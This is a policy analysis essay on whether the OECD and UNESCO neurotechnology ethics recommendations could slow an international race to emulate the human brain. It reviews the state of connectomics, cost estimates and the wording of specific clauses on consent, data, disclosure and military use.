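# Could Neurotechnology Ethics Norms Slow a Race to Emulate the Human Brain?

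## What is brain emulation, and why might states race for it?

Whole brain emulation (emulation for short) means building a computer model of a particular brain that is accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. A human emulation would be a program that could reason, speak and learn as the original person did. Its owner could store and copy it like other software.

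Governments have begun to adopt ethical standards for neurotechnology, the devices and procedures that measure, analyse or alter the nervous system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued a Recommendation in 2019. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect the brain, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation in 2025. These texts were written mainly with medical devices, consumer headsets and the privacy of brain recordings in mind. How much they could slow a state racing its rivals to emulate the human brain depends on what such a programme involves and why a state would race.

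### Emulation, simulation and AI

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the field, builds on Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail. The report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

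They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain of the person who wrote it. An emulation of that brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing. AI in general differs from emulation in the same way. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) compares today's language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles.

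Generic brain simulations have the opposite weakness. They copy the brain's general design, but their details are guesses. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs (the graphics chips that also run AI). They gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation did not reproduce any real person's wiring.

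A brain-computer interface, by contrast, is an implant or headset that reads signals from a living brain or sends signals into it. It captures very little of the brain. According to Schons, implanted electrode arrays usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time.

Schons expects the first human-scale models to pool data from many brains, so they would resemble a human being but not any particular person. Such models would not count as emulations under the strict definition above, but a government that wanted the work done might not care.

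### The steps of a programme

A programme to emulate a human brain would have to get through seven steps.

1. Obtain a brain. Current mapping methods destroy the tissue, so the brain has to come from someone who has died.
2. Preserve it. Chemicals fix the structure in place before it decays.
3. Image it. Technicians cut the brain into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue up to twentyfold with a polymer so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections.
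4. Reconstruct the connectome, the map of the neurons and the connections between them. Software traces each neuron from image to image and people correct its errors. A fly neuron takes a proofreader 20 to 30 minutes, a mouse neuron 40 hours or more.
5. Build the model. Programmers write equations for each neuron and fill in the numbers. The connectome supplies only some of them. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what it leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Recordings from living brains have to supply the rest, or researchers must infer it from the tissue.
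6. Run it, on a large computer and with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out movements.
7. Copy it. Once the model runs, a second one needs no second brain, only more hardware.

The work with human tissue ends at step 3. From step 4, the programme looks to outsiders much like any other large computing project, except when it needs new recordings from living brains.

### Where the science stands in late 2026

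Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The field began in earnest in 1986 with a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. The largest whole-brain map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Its makers described it in a 2025 preprint and announced its publication in September 2026. The map contains 166,700 neurons, and anyone can use its data. It took 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing part of the tracing, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

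Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The block holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People have proofread only a small share of the mapped neurons. The human counterpart, called H01, covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain.

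Mapping a brain's wiring may turn out to be easier than recording its activity. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. The best attempts have captured about half of the worm's neurons and some 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, at speeds too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a mammalian connectome difficult but possible, whereas physics severely limits recording a whole mammalian brain at this resolution. Large emulations will therefore depend on working out what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

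In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, paused to clean dust from its antennae and ate. According to Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, the chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes joining existing models together. One represents the fly's brain as roughly 140,000 very simple neurons wired according to a connectome. Another is a simulated body with 87 joints. The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The team used a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and set by hand how strongly each affected things like turning speed. Separate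 controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The simulated fly's vision had little influence on its behavior, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

Neuroscientists outside the company have been scathing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some accuse Eon of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. In September, after hobbyists used the new male connectome to make virtual flies play video games, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" and that getting an intact connectome to produce a full loop from sensation to movement was still a research problem.

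The strongest objection to treating lifelike behaviour as evidence of emulation comes from an experiment in *The digital sphinx*. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The creature walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network rather than the worm's wiring. Brunton and colleagues argue that random wiring would have worked equally well.

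That does not make the fly worthless. The brain model inside it had earlier reproduced, with no body attached, some of the neural activity that sugar sets off in real flies, and this came from the wiring. It is a useful model of a few circuits. Eon itself warns against reading the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. (Philip Shiu, who worked on both the brain model and the virtual fly, is also one of the five authors of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so the field's main survey is not a wholly outside view.)

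Costs have fallen faster than most people expected. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons, who led the survey, now thinks one could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. Much of the change comes from software such as PATHFINDER, a Google tracing tool that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. The table gives his estimates for the remaining stages.

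| Animal | Neurons in the brain | First complete connectome | First convincing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | done | around $100 million, in three to eight years |
| Mouse | about 70 million | low hundreds of millions of dollars | about $1 billion, in the 2030s |
| Human | about 86 billion | about $100 billion at today's equipment costs | tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |

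The estimate in the last row implicitly assumes that mapping will get much cheaper, since it puts the cost of a complete human emulation below today's price for the connectome alone. Schons says that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, the American research institute where one of the survey's authors works, also treats human emulation as something that will happen, and puts it a few decades away.

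No government has announced a programme to emulate a human brain, and the field's surveys mention none. Public money funds research on mouse brains instead. The US National Institutes of Health began a project in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists a coalition of governments on the scale of the Human Genome Project, but only as an idea that would cost more than $10 billion and is at least a decade away. A secret programme is conceivable, but there is no public sign of one.

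### Why a state might hurry

States might race because of what step 7 would let an owner do. Training one human expert takes decades, but the owner of an emulated expert could make a thousand copies as soon as the hardware was available, and on faster hardware each copy would think faster than the original did. The owner could put the copies to work on science, intelligence or weapons, and on the next generation of emulations, so an early lead would help produce a larger one. A government that accepts this reasoning has a motive to hurry even if it would prefer that nobody built emulations, because it fears living with a rival that built them first.

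80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, supports the opening steps of the argument in its profile *Whole brain emulation*. It expects digital people to bring rapid economic growth. It adds that because they would neither age nor die, they could lock in a set of values for a very long time, in the worst case those of a stable totalitarian regime. We can infer from this that states might race to develop emulation, but the inference relies on a weak assumption, that the leading state would keep its lead.

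Early emulations would probably be few and slow. Schons estimates that a human-scale model made of the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data. The Fudan simulation ran 120 times slower than real time. At those rates, a thousand copies would need 20 million GPUs, and the first owner would have only a handful of slow emulations while its rivals caught up or stole the file. A decisive lead would require hardware to become cheap before rivals had emulations of their own.

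States can also act out of fear rather than on such calculations. In a 2013 paper cited by 80,000 Hours, Eth and colleagues identified two major uncertainties about emulation, one of which was whether the culture around it would become cooperative or competitive. They thought moderately cooperative use was the most likely outcome. If they are right that the culture is not yet settled, norms could help shape it.

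A bigger doubt is that AI has already taken the role emulation was supposed to fill. AI companies now sell intelligence that an owner can copy, speed up and put to work, and it requires no brain donor, microscopes or theory of the neuron. A state with 20,000 spare GPUs could run either one slow emulated human or a great many copies of an AI model. 80,000 Hours makes its forecast conditional on other forms of AI not arriving first, and concedes that emulations may be less intelligent than those forms. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but says he is now less certain of that, given how fast AI is advancing.

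This seems to mean the race is unlikely to start for the reason its theorists gave, but other reasons remain. An emulation might inherit human motives and be easier to understand than an AI. That could appeal to a government that had stopped trusting its AI systems or had agreed with others to limit them. AI could also make emulation cheaper, though Schons doubts it would dramatically shorten the whole path to emulation, since chemistry and physics limit how fast anyone can preserve, stain and image tissue.

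### How a norm could act as a brake

If a race began, the rules that applied to it would differ greatly in legal force. Binding law creates legal duties, through treaties for the states that join them and through constitutions and statutes within a country. Chile's amendment, for example, is binding only in Chile. Soft law consists of international standards that states agree to without a legal obligation to follow them, such as the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations. No court can enforce these recommendations against a government, but legislators can copy their wording into statutes, funders can write it into grant conditions, and other states can press a government to do what it endorsed.

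A norm of any legal form acts as a brake if it makes a state stop, delay, limit or disclose an emulation programme that it would otherwise have pursued. This definition leaves open whether slowing emulation would be good. A statute might, for example, ban imaging a brain without the donor's written consent, or ban running a human emulation at all. But the government most tempted to break such a statute can usually amend it.

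Norms can also make a programme slower and more expensive by requiring consent procedures, ethics review and data protection. The expense hardly matters at this scale, since $100 million spent on compliance would add 1% to a $10 billion programme. But a state that believes it is racing will resent the delay from a six-month review far more than the expense.

Disclosure could affect the fear that drives a race. If states had to register or report emulation work, each could see how far the others had got. A government might relax if it learned that nobody was close, or speed up if it learned that a rival was. Even without such rules, the scale of the work would make it harder to hide. Wellcome's plan for the mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. A human brain is roughly 1,000 times larger, so the same method at the same pace would need about 20,000 microscopes.

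Finally, norms can change what scientists are willing to do. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and no more than about 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. If a few dozen of the people who know how to preserve and image a whole brain refused to join a human emulation programme that lacked consent and outside oversight, the state would have to train replacements. Schons says these skills take years or decades of hands-on practice to acquire. Refusal matters most while the field is this small, and a state prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars would soon expand it.

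## What does the OECD Recommendation say about emulation?

On 11 December 2019, the OECD adopted the first international standard for neurotechnology, the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology*. It explicitly covers emulation, because it defines neurotechnology as devices and procedures that access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate or "emulate the structure and function of the neural systems of natural persons".

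The word "emulate" appears nowhere else in the text, and the OECD did not define it. The neuroethicist James Giordano had used almost the same list of verbs in a 2012 definition, so the drafters probably took the word from earlier usage and were not thinking of whole brain emulation.

The Recommendation's definition adds the words "of natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies. On a strict reading, this excludes emulations of worms, flies and mice, which make up nearly all existing work. It is also unclear whether the definition covers dead donors, because legal personality ends at death in most legal systems, and an emulation programme would begin with a dead person's brain. But the definition may be wider than it looks in another respect, because the everyday sense of "emulate" is looser than Sandberg and Bostrom's. A generous reader could include even a generic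 model such as the Fudan simulation.

The OECD's *Neurotechnology* page, its current introduction to the subject, describes the field as devices and procedures that access, monitor, assess or influence the brain and nervous system. Emulation has dropped out. The legal text still includes it, but an official who read only the summary would never know. (UNESCO's 2025 definition is different again.)

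### Does "for health" exclude a strategic programme?

The Recommendation's first operative clause limits its purpose to "responsible innovation in neurotechnology for health". The OECD defines health broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being, but even that definition would hardly cover a government project to emulate the brains of weapons scientists.

Such a government could argue that the Recommendation does not apply to it. The headings of principles 1 and 3 repeat the health limit, and the duty to inform research participants covers only brain data "collected for health purposes". The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), a guide for governments implementing the Recommendation, also describes its subject as health-related neurotechnology.

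However, the OECD put the limit in the purpose clause, not in the definition. The "actors" the text addresses include public organisations engaged in research, development or use, with no exemption for defence or security. The preamble notes that people can use neurotechnology developed for health in unintended ways, and principle 9 addresses such uses.

Under principle 1(c), public support for neurotechnology should follow "the greatest health needs". A state that spent tens of billions of dollars on emulation to get ahead of a rival would find it hard to reconcile the spending with this commitment.

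The Recommendation seems to apply to any emulation programme that grows out of medical neuroscience. A real programme almost certainly would, because the methods for preserving, imaging and tracing brain tissue come from that field. A programme that was separate and strategic from the start would more naturally fall outside the Recommendation. But no court rules on what a Recommendation means, so each government interprets it for itself. A government could also call the work dementia research for years, and the early steps would look much the same if that were true.

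### The nine principles

The Recommendation sets out nine principles:

1. Promote responsible innovation that addresses health challenges.
2. Give priority to assessing safety.
3. Make neurotechnology for health inclusive and available to those who need it.
4. Foster scientific collaboration across countries, sectors and disciplines.
5. Enable public deliberation.
6. Equip oversight and advisory bodies to handle new issues.
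7. Safeguard personal brain data.
8. Promote stewardship and trust in the public and private sectors.
9. Anticipate and monitor unintended use and misuse.

The Recommendation lists 43 more specific points under these headings. Most begin with a mild verb such as "encourage", "promote" or "foster". Only three contain the word "prevent", one in principle 1 and two in principle 9, and these are the closest the OECD came to a prohibition. None of the 43 points sets a threshold at which work should stop. The toolkit, which groups its advice under 13 goals, is even milder because it describes what policymakers, funders and others "could" do.

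### Freedom and misuse

Under principle 1(e), governments and other actors should "prevent neurotechnology innovation that seeks to affect freedom and self-determination", particularly where it would worsen discrimination or exclusion. Taken literally, this is far too broad, because it covers an implant that increases a paralysed woman's self-determination by letting her type. The OECD can't have meant to stop that, so readers have to take "affect" to mean "affect harmfully".

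The word "seeks" also makes intention the test. A state that emulated a dead dissident to question the copy about his living friends would fail it. A state that wanted a thousand copies of a good cryptographer probably would not, and the usual argument for a race is about states of that kind. The text is about natural persons and individuals, and nothing in it suggests that software could be either, although emulations might have freedom of their own to lose if they were conscious.

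Principle 9(c) has a similar test. It covers activities that purposely affect people's freedom in order to influence their decisions, for example through intrusive surveillance or the manipulation of brain states. Principle 9(a) is wider because it also covers unintended effects. It says actors should promote mechanisms to anticipate and prevent potentially harmful unintended uses and impacts, including long-term ones, before deployment. A government that took this seriously would have to work out, before running the first emulation, how copying human minds might affect employment, security and the copies themselves.

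The OECD did not define "misuse" or "unintended use", which weakens the Recommendation. A state in a race will not see its own programme as misuse, though it may well see its rival's that way.

Some of the OECD's practical advice could encourage that habit. The toolkit suggests planning for "dual-risk" scenarios to focus attention on import and export controls for neurotechnology device components. It also suggests including national security advisers in safety audits and having developers consider the strategic implications of the technology's spread. This is reasonable advice for a government worried about terrorists or hostile states, but export controls restrain other countries' programmes. If one group of states stopped selling electron microscopes to another, the ban would slow the second group's work and also confirm its suspicion that a race had begun.

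A German example in the same toolkit comes closer to self-restraint because it applies to a country's own scientists, though it was not designed for neurotechnology. The national academy of sciences and the main research funder helped research institutions set up independent ethics committees for security-relevant research. Following the committees' guidance can help researchers qualify for government funding.

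### Foresight and public appraisal

Principle 5(e) encourages open appraisal of neurotechnology to inform public debate about its "longer-term trajectory". Of the 43 points, this may be the most useful for slowing a race. A proper appraisal of emulation would have to cover who was working on it, how far they had got and what the remaining steps would cost. Principle 6(e) adds that actors should develop the institutional capacity for such foresight. The toolkit suggests standing interdisciplinary teams, scenario planning and public international repositories of technology assessments.

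If the leading states published comparable assessments, each could check its fears against the others' evidence. They could also discount hype, which, under principle 8(c), actors should avoid in their own public statements. In the case of the Eon fly, a government with competent assessors would have known within days that nobody had uploaded an animal, while a government without them might have thought it was falling behind.

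Both principles, however, concern the technology in general. A government could publish a good assessment of emulation without mentioning its own laboratory. Foresight can also start a race, since the office that monitors emulation would also warn a minister if a rival were ahead. So far, the toolkit's examples address more immediate concerns. They include a European roadmap for brain-computer interfaces, a US government briefing on the same devices and a World Economic Forum map of neurotechnology's social implications.

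### Personal brain data

Principle 7 protects "personal brain data", which the OECD defines as data on the functioning or structure of an identifiable individual's brain that include unique information about that person's physiology, health or mental states. Because the definition includes structure, a connectome made from a known donor's brain would be personal brain data even if nobody had ever recorded the brain's activity, at least if the principle applies after death.

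The principle requires adequate means of obtaining consent, with special consideration for people with limited capacity to decide. Individuals should have opportunities to choose how others use and share their data, including the option to delete them. Data holders should keep the data secure and traceable and protect them from unauthorised use.

Several of these points fit emulation badly. A dead donor cannot ask for deletion, and the Recommendation does not specify who could ask instead, or whether deleting the data would also mean deleting a model built from them. Pooled data, which Schons expects the first human-scale models to use, are another gap because they stop being personal brain data once nobody can identify the individuals.

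Traceability could do more to restrain a programme. If a laboratory had to record where each scan came from and who received a copy, an inspector could later work out whether scans collected for medical purposes had been used in a strategic programme. Security is less clearly a restraint, because strict confidentiality protects donors but also gives a government a respectable reason to keep outsiders away from its data.

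The toolkit narrows the protection, apparently unintentionally. It recommends special safeguards for "neural data", meaning data from biosensors that measure or monitor an individual's physiological, biological or behavioural activities and could reveal mental states. An electron microscope photographing slices of preserved tissue doesn't monitor anyone's activities. A statute that copied this wording would protect data from a consumer headset but could leave out a complete map of a human brain. The 2019 wording is better for protecting such maps.

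One of the toolkit's examples comes close to the later steps of an emulation programme. In 2024, Japan's Center for Information and Neural Networks published consent-form templates for collecting brain data and using them to build AI models. A consent form for emulation would need to cover much more, but it could build on these templates.

### Open science could speed up a race

Principle 4 may well bring human emulation closer. Under 4(b), actors should foster consortia in which public institutes, companies and patient groups do early-stage research together. Under 4(d), they should support an international culture of open science, with joint infrastructure for "sharing, aggregating, auditing, and archiving data".

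To emulate a brain, a team needs connectomes, recordings from living brains and common formats for combining them, all of which are cheaper to download than to make. The male fly connectome, for instance, is free to anyone, including a military laboratory. The OECD's examples of good practice include OpenNeuro, a US-funded platform for sharing brain scans and recordings, and EBRAINS, a European one that also offers software and computing facilities. Ordinary brain scans are too coarse to yield a connectome, so these platforms are not enough to emulate a human brain today. If they came to hold cell-level human data, they would save a latecomer years of work.

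Open science can also ease a race in two ways. Shared data shrink the leader's advantage, which gives states less reason to race. Joint infrastructure also lets scientists from rival countries see one another's work, and the OECD's list includes auditing. Both effects depend on states continuing to share as the work approaches human scale. The principle applies only "as appropriate", so a state can use everyone's mouse data and then keep its human data to itself. For now, open science probably speeds up emulation more than it calms fears, because the data are useful immediately and there is no race yet to calm.

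### Who has signed up, and to what

According to the OECD, which has 38 members, 39 countries had adhered to the Recommendation by April 2024. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. China and Russia are not members, nor are they among the eight candidates that Radio Romania International listed in June 2026: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand.

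The OECD Council invites non-members to adhere to the Recommendation. Neither China nor Russia is known to have done so, although the OECD held a workshop for the project in Shanghai in 2018. So if the race were between the United States and China, only the United States would have endorsed the text.

The Recommendation could spread through OECD membership talks. Romania Insider's *Germany reaffirms support for Romania's OECD accession* reports that the OECD's science committee assessed whether Romania could implement the organisation's science and technology instruments. A candidate has a strong reason to pass that assessment, but this gives the OECD no leverage over a great power that doesn't want to join.

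Adhering to the Recommendation creates no legal duty. The OECD expects adherents to do their "utmost to fully implement" a Recommendation, and members that don't intend to comply usually abstain when it comes up for adoption. There are no inspections or penalties, but earlier OECD privacy guidelines influenced national law.

The toolkit gives an idea of what they have done so far, but many of its examples are older than the Recommendation or came from somewhere else. Since 2011, for instance, France has restricted the purposes for which anyone may record brain activity. France's charter on responsible neurotechnology does come after the Recommendation, as the research ministry adopted it in 2022. By March 2024 it had 34 signatories from the public and private sectors.

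The Council also told its science committee to monitor implementation and report within five years, by 11 December 2024. No such report has surfaced in public, so there are no public official findings on whether adherents have followed the Recommendation. In its annual update on standards, the OECD (2025) listed 11 Recommendations whose implementation reports had gone to its committees or Council between May 2024 and June 2025, and the one on neurotechnology was not among them. The committee may have reported since then or kept its findings internal.

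The OECD needs to report only every ten years after the first report, which makes the reports nearly useless to a state worried about a rival. Schons estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s, perhaps between two reports.

The OECD has meanwhile turned to commercial data, presenting a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026 based partly on a study of 16 companies in six member countries. According to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the paper's recommendations include clearer responsibilities for those who control and process the data, common standards, secure sharing and better international cooperation. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, pointed out that the companies dealt with medical device regulators but almost none had been in touch with a data protection authority.

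## What did UNESCO's member states agree in 2025?

On 11 November 2025, at a conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It took effect the next day, according to Smedley (2025). The Recommendation is a more promising way to slow an emulation race than the OECD's text because China and Russia belong to UNESCO and because it covers uses of neurotechnology outside health.

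The wording is less promising. Independent experts wrote the first draft in 2024, and governments revised it in 2025. The experts' draft was stricter on military uses, disclosure and consent than the wording quoted from later versions.

### How experts and governments wrote it

The process began in 2021 with a report by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee that listed commercial dangers such as neuromarketing. UNESCO added that the same risks could cause serious problems "when dealing with non-democratic governments". In November 2023 the General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, called for a formal recommendation.

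*UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026), a set of slides by the acting head of UNESCO's ethics division, gives the timetable from there. A group of 24 experts first met in April 2024. Consultations in June and July covered 110 countries, and the experts finished their draft in August. UNESCO sent it to governments in September and gave them until the end of the year to comment. From 12 to 16 May 2025, 160 experts from 80 countries met to negotiate the final wording, with observers present. UNESCO's announcement, carried by the Azerbaijan State News Agency, reports more than 8,000 contributions in total.

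The May meeting ended in unanimous agreement, according to The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), which also quotes much of the May text. The quotations are selective, so a clause missing from them may still have been in the text. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's brochure *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, written with the Canadian and German commissions, summarises the main policy clauses of the version that states adopted in November and gives their paragraph numbers.

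### What the Recommendation obliges states to do

States do not have to follow the recommendation. *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025), a UN News article, describes a UNESCO recommendation as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. The brochure could mislead readers on this point because it lists things that member states "shall" do. Nearly all the clauses that The Sociable quotes use "should".

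Under the May text, states should advance the ethics of neurotechnology "according to their specific contexts, governing structures and constitutional provisions". A government that felt threatened by a rival's programme could easily argue that the threat was part of its specific context.

UNESCO membership brings two procedural duties. UNESCO's Constitution, which is a treaty, requires each member to submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. For the 2025 recommendation, that deadline fell in November 2026. A government could meet this duty in full by sending the text to its parliament, even if it then did nothing more. Members must also report on what they have done about the recommendation, at times that the General Conference sets.

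The Recommendation could still gain legal force indirectly. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law firm's summary, suggests that legislators could use the Recommendation as a starting point and that regulators could cite it when they enforce existing privacy law. It also says that UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. The timing weakens this precedent, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted the AI Recommendation.

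### Does it cover emulation?

According to Feinholz, UNESCO counts a tool or procedure as neurotechnology if it can "directly measure, access, monitor, analyze, predict or modulate" the nervous system and its purpose is to understand, influence, restore or anticipate that system's structure and function. The definition leaves out the verb "emulate", which the OECD had included. The experts knew of the OECD's work, since they mentioned the organisation in their preamble, but there is no sign that they left the word out to exempt emulation.

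Imaging a brain fits the definition well. An electron microscope that photographs slices of brain tissue helps a laboratory analyse the nervous system and understand its structure. A running emulation fits less well, because there is no nervous system left to measure or modulate. The closest verb in the definition is "predict". A laboratory that used an emulation to forecast how human brains would react to a drug would be predicting the nervous system's function, but a laboratory that used it to break codes probably would not be.

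In unofficial comments on the 2024 draft, Bulgaria (2024) objected that almost anything could fall under the definition of neurotechnology, even questionnaires, and asked whether police tasers counted. Bulgaria also proposed adding tools that measure the nervous system "indirectly". The later definition includes "measure" but keeps "directly".

The data clauses are a firmer basis for covering emulation. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) defines neural data as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system, including direct measurements of neuronal structure. The later accounts keep structure in the definition. A human connectome is data about structure, so the Recommendation should cover it regardless of which machine produced it or whether the work was medical. But the draft applies only to humans, so it leaves out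 emulations of animals, as the OECD's text does.

According to *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), paragraph 17 of the adopted text calls for consistent ethical principles for neural data and for any other data that allow inferences about mental states. UNESCO had in mind data such as eye movements and heart rate. But an emulation's answers to questions could reveal what its donor had known and believed, so they would arguably count too.

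Under paragraph 85, states should consider treating all these data as sensitive personal data. UNESCO's definition of neural data, unlike the OECD's definition of personal brain data, does not depend on whether anyone can identify the individual. It is less clear whether the safeguards for personal data would still apply to scans with the names removed or data pooled from many brains. An emulation of one person would be a simpler case, since it might remember its donor's name and so identify the donor.

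### Military uses and weapons

In paragraph 10 of their draft, the experts promoted the peaceful use of neurotechnology and sought to raise awareness of the "profound ethical challenges and threats" of its military and security applications. In paragraph 74, they asked states to set clear prohibitions. They wrote that nobody should use neurotechnology for purposes including interrogation without consent, "development or deployment of weapons targeted at the nervous system", social control and surveillance of mental states.

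Much of that list is in the May text as The Sociable quotes it. The bans on non-consensual interrogation and social control remain, and the second now also covers torture. The draft's phrase about weapons, which came between those two bans, and its request for clear prohibitions are absent from the quoted text. The draft also called on governments to "adopt legislation" with oversight to "enforce" these limits. In the quoted May text, governments should "ensure" responsible use, with oversight, which should now be independent, to "foster" compliance.

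The wording on surveillance also seems to have narrowed. Both the draft and the May text rejected surveillance of mental states without qualification. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO, paragraph 75 of the adopted version rules out only "arbitrary and/or unlawful" surveillance. A state that needed recordings from living brains to build its models could pass a law authorising them, then argue that they were neither arbitrary nor unlawful.

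The missing weapons clause was about weapons that attack the nervous system, such as nerve agents. A state would not have broken it merely by emulating its best weapons designers, but it would have if it used an emulated brain to test which chemicals disabled people fastest, which is a plausible use. Paragraph 10 was only a statement of concern, but keeping it would have made it harder for a defence ministry to claim that the Recommendation had nothing to do with its work.

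Part of paragraph 10 appears to survive, because the brochure still lists peaceful use among the Recommendation's characteristics. Governments have argued for decades, especially about outer space, over whether "peaceful" means non-military or only non-aggressive. A state racing to emulate the brain would choose the second meaning and call its programme defensive.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covers the UNESCO Recommendation, the OECD's and others in *Neurotechnologies and their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026). It finds that governance efforts have so far not considered military applications.

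### Disclosure of government programmes

Paragraph 75 was the draft's most useful clause for a race to emulate the human brain. It called on governments to make the neurotechnology projects they sponsor disclose their objectives, methods, intended uses and effects on society. A state that complied would have had to announce that it was trying to emulate a human brain and say how it intended to use the emulation, which would have given rivals far more information than they could get by counting microscopes.

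The duty had two large exceptions. It applied only "wherever possible", and it allowed limits on disclosing "certain sensitive information". Any government that feared a rival would have used both. The clause would still have had some effect, because a state that published details of its other brain projects but kept one secret would invite questions about the secret project.

Bulgaria called the paragraph "problematic", objecting that the duty applied only to publicly funded work, which would give private research an advantage. It also worried that the exception for sensitive information would let companies stop researchers from publishing. Other governments also commented, and any that disliked the paragraph may have had different reasons.

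The Sociable quotes only the paragraph's first sentence, under which states should be open and accountable about how they fund, supervise and regulate neurotechnology, especially when public money pays for brain research. The quotation leaves out the duty to disclose each project's aims and methods.

A state could satisfy the shorter version by publishing its rules, its budget and the names of its ethics committees. Its rivals would learn how much it spent on brain research but not whether the money was for treating dementia or for emulating people. They would have learned that too under the longer clause, because it covered intended uses.

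### Consent, or a law instead

Paragraph 49 of the experts' draft required "free and informed consent" for collecting, processing, modifying or sharing neural data. Paragraph 83 added that laws should require an explicit opt-in for any sharing.

The adopted version seems to accept a legal basis as an alternative to explicit opt-in. The UK National Commission for UNESCO summarises paragraphs 49 and 86 as calling for policies that safeguard neural data, for example by requiring "explicit opt-in or a legal basis", with an exception for life-threatening medical emergencies. Horiuchi similarly describes paragraph 86 as addressing data shared without "an appropriate legal basis or explicit opt-in".

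An innocent explanation for this is that European data protection law treats consent as only one of several lawful grounds for using someone's data, and hospitals could not function if it were the only one. But a government that wants brains for a national emulation programme would also write the programme's legal basis. Some countries already presume consent to organ donation, and some let medical schools use unclaimed bodies. A government could extend either rule to brain scanning with a short amendment.

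The May text's consent rules protect the living much better than the dead. The text calls for prior, free and informed consent to any use of neurotechnology on a person, and for a right to withdraw at any time. If someone cannot consent, a legal representative must agree and act in that person's best interest. These rules would cover volunteers whose brain activity a programme recorded. They fit a dead donor poorly, because a dead person cannot withdraw and has no obvious best interest. The dead would therefore depend on the data clauses, which include the words "or a legal basis".

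The draft also contained two data rules that would have caused problems for emulation even with consent. Data minimisation means collecting no more than the task requires. An emulation programme collects everything it can, though its developers could argue that the task requires all of it. Purpose limitation, which means using data only for the purpose for which they were collected, would be harder to avoid. It would stop a government from building a strategic emulation with scans that families had donated for dementia research.

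### The value of peace

The draft set out eight values, including "Commitment to peace, fairness and justice in society". Feinholz's list of seven omits this one but otherwise closely matches the draft's. Inside Privacy's summary of the adopted values does not mention peace either.

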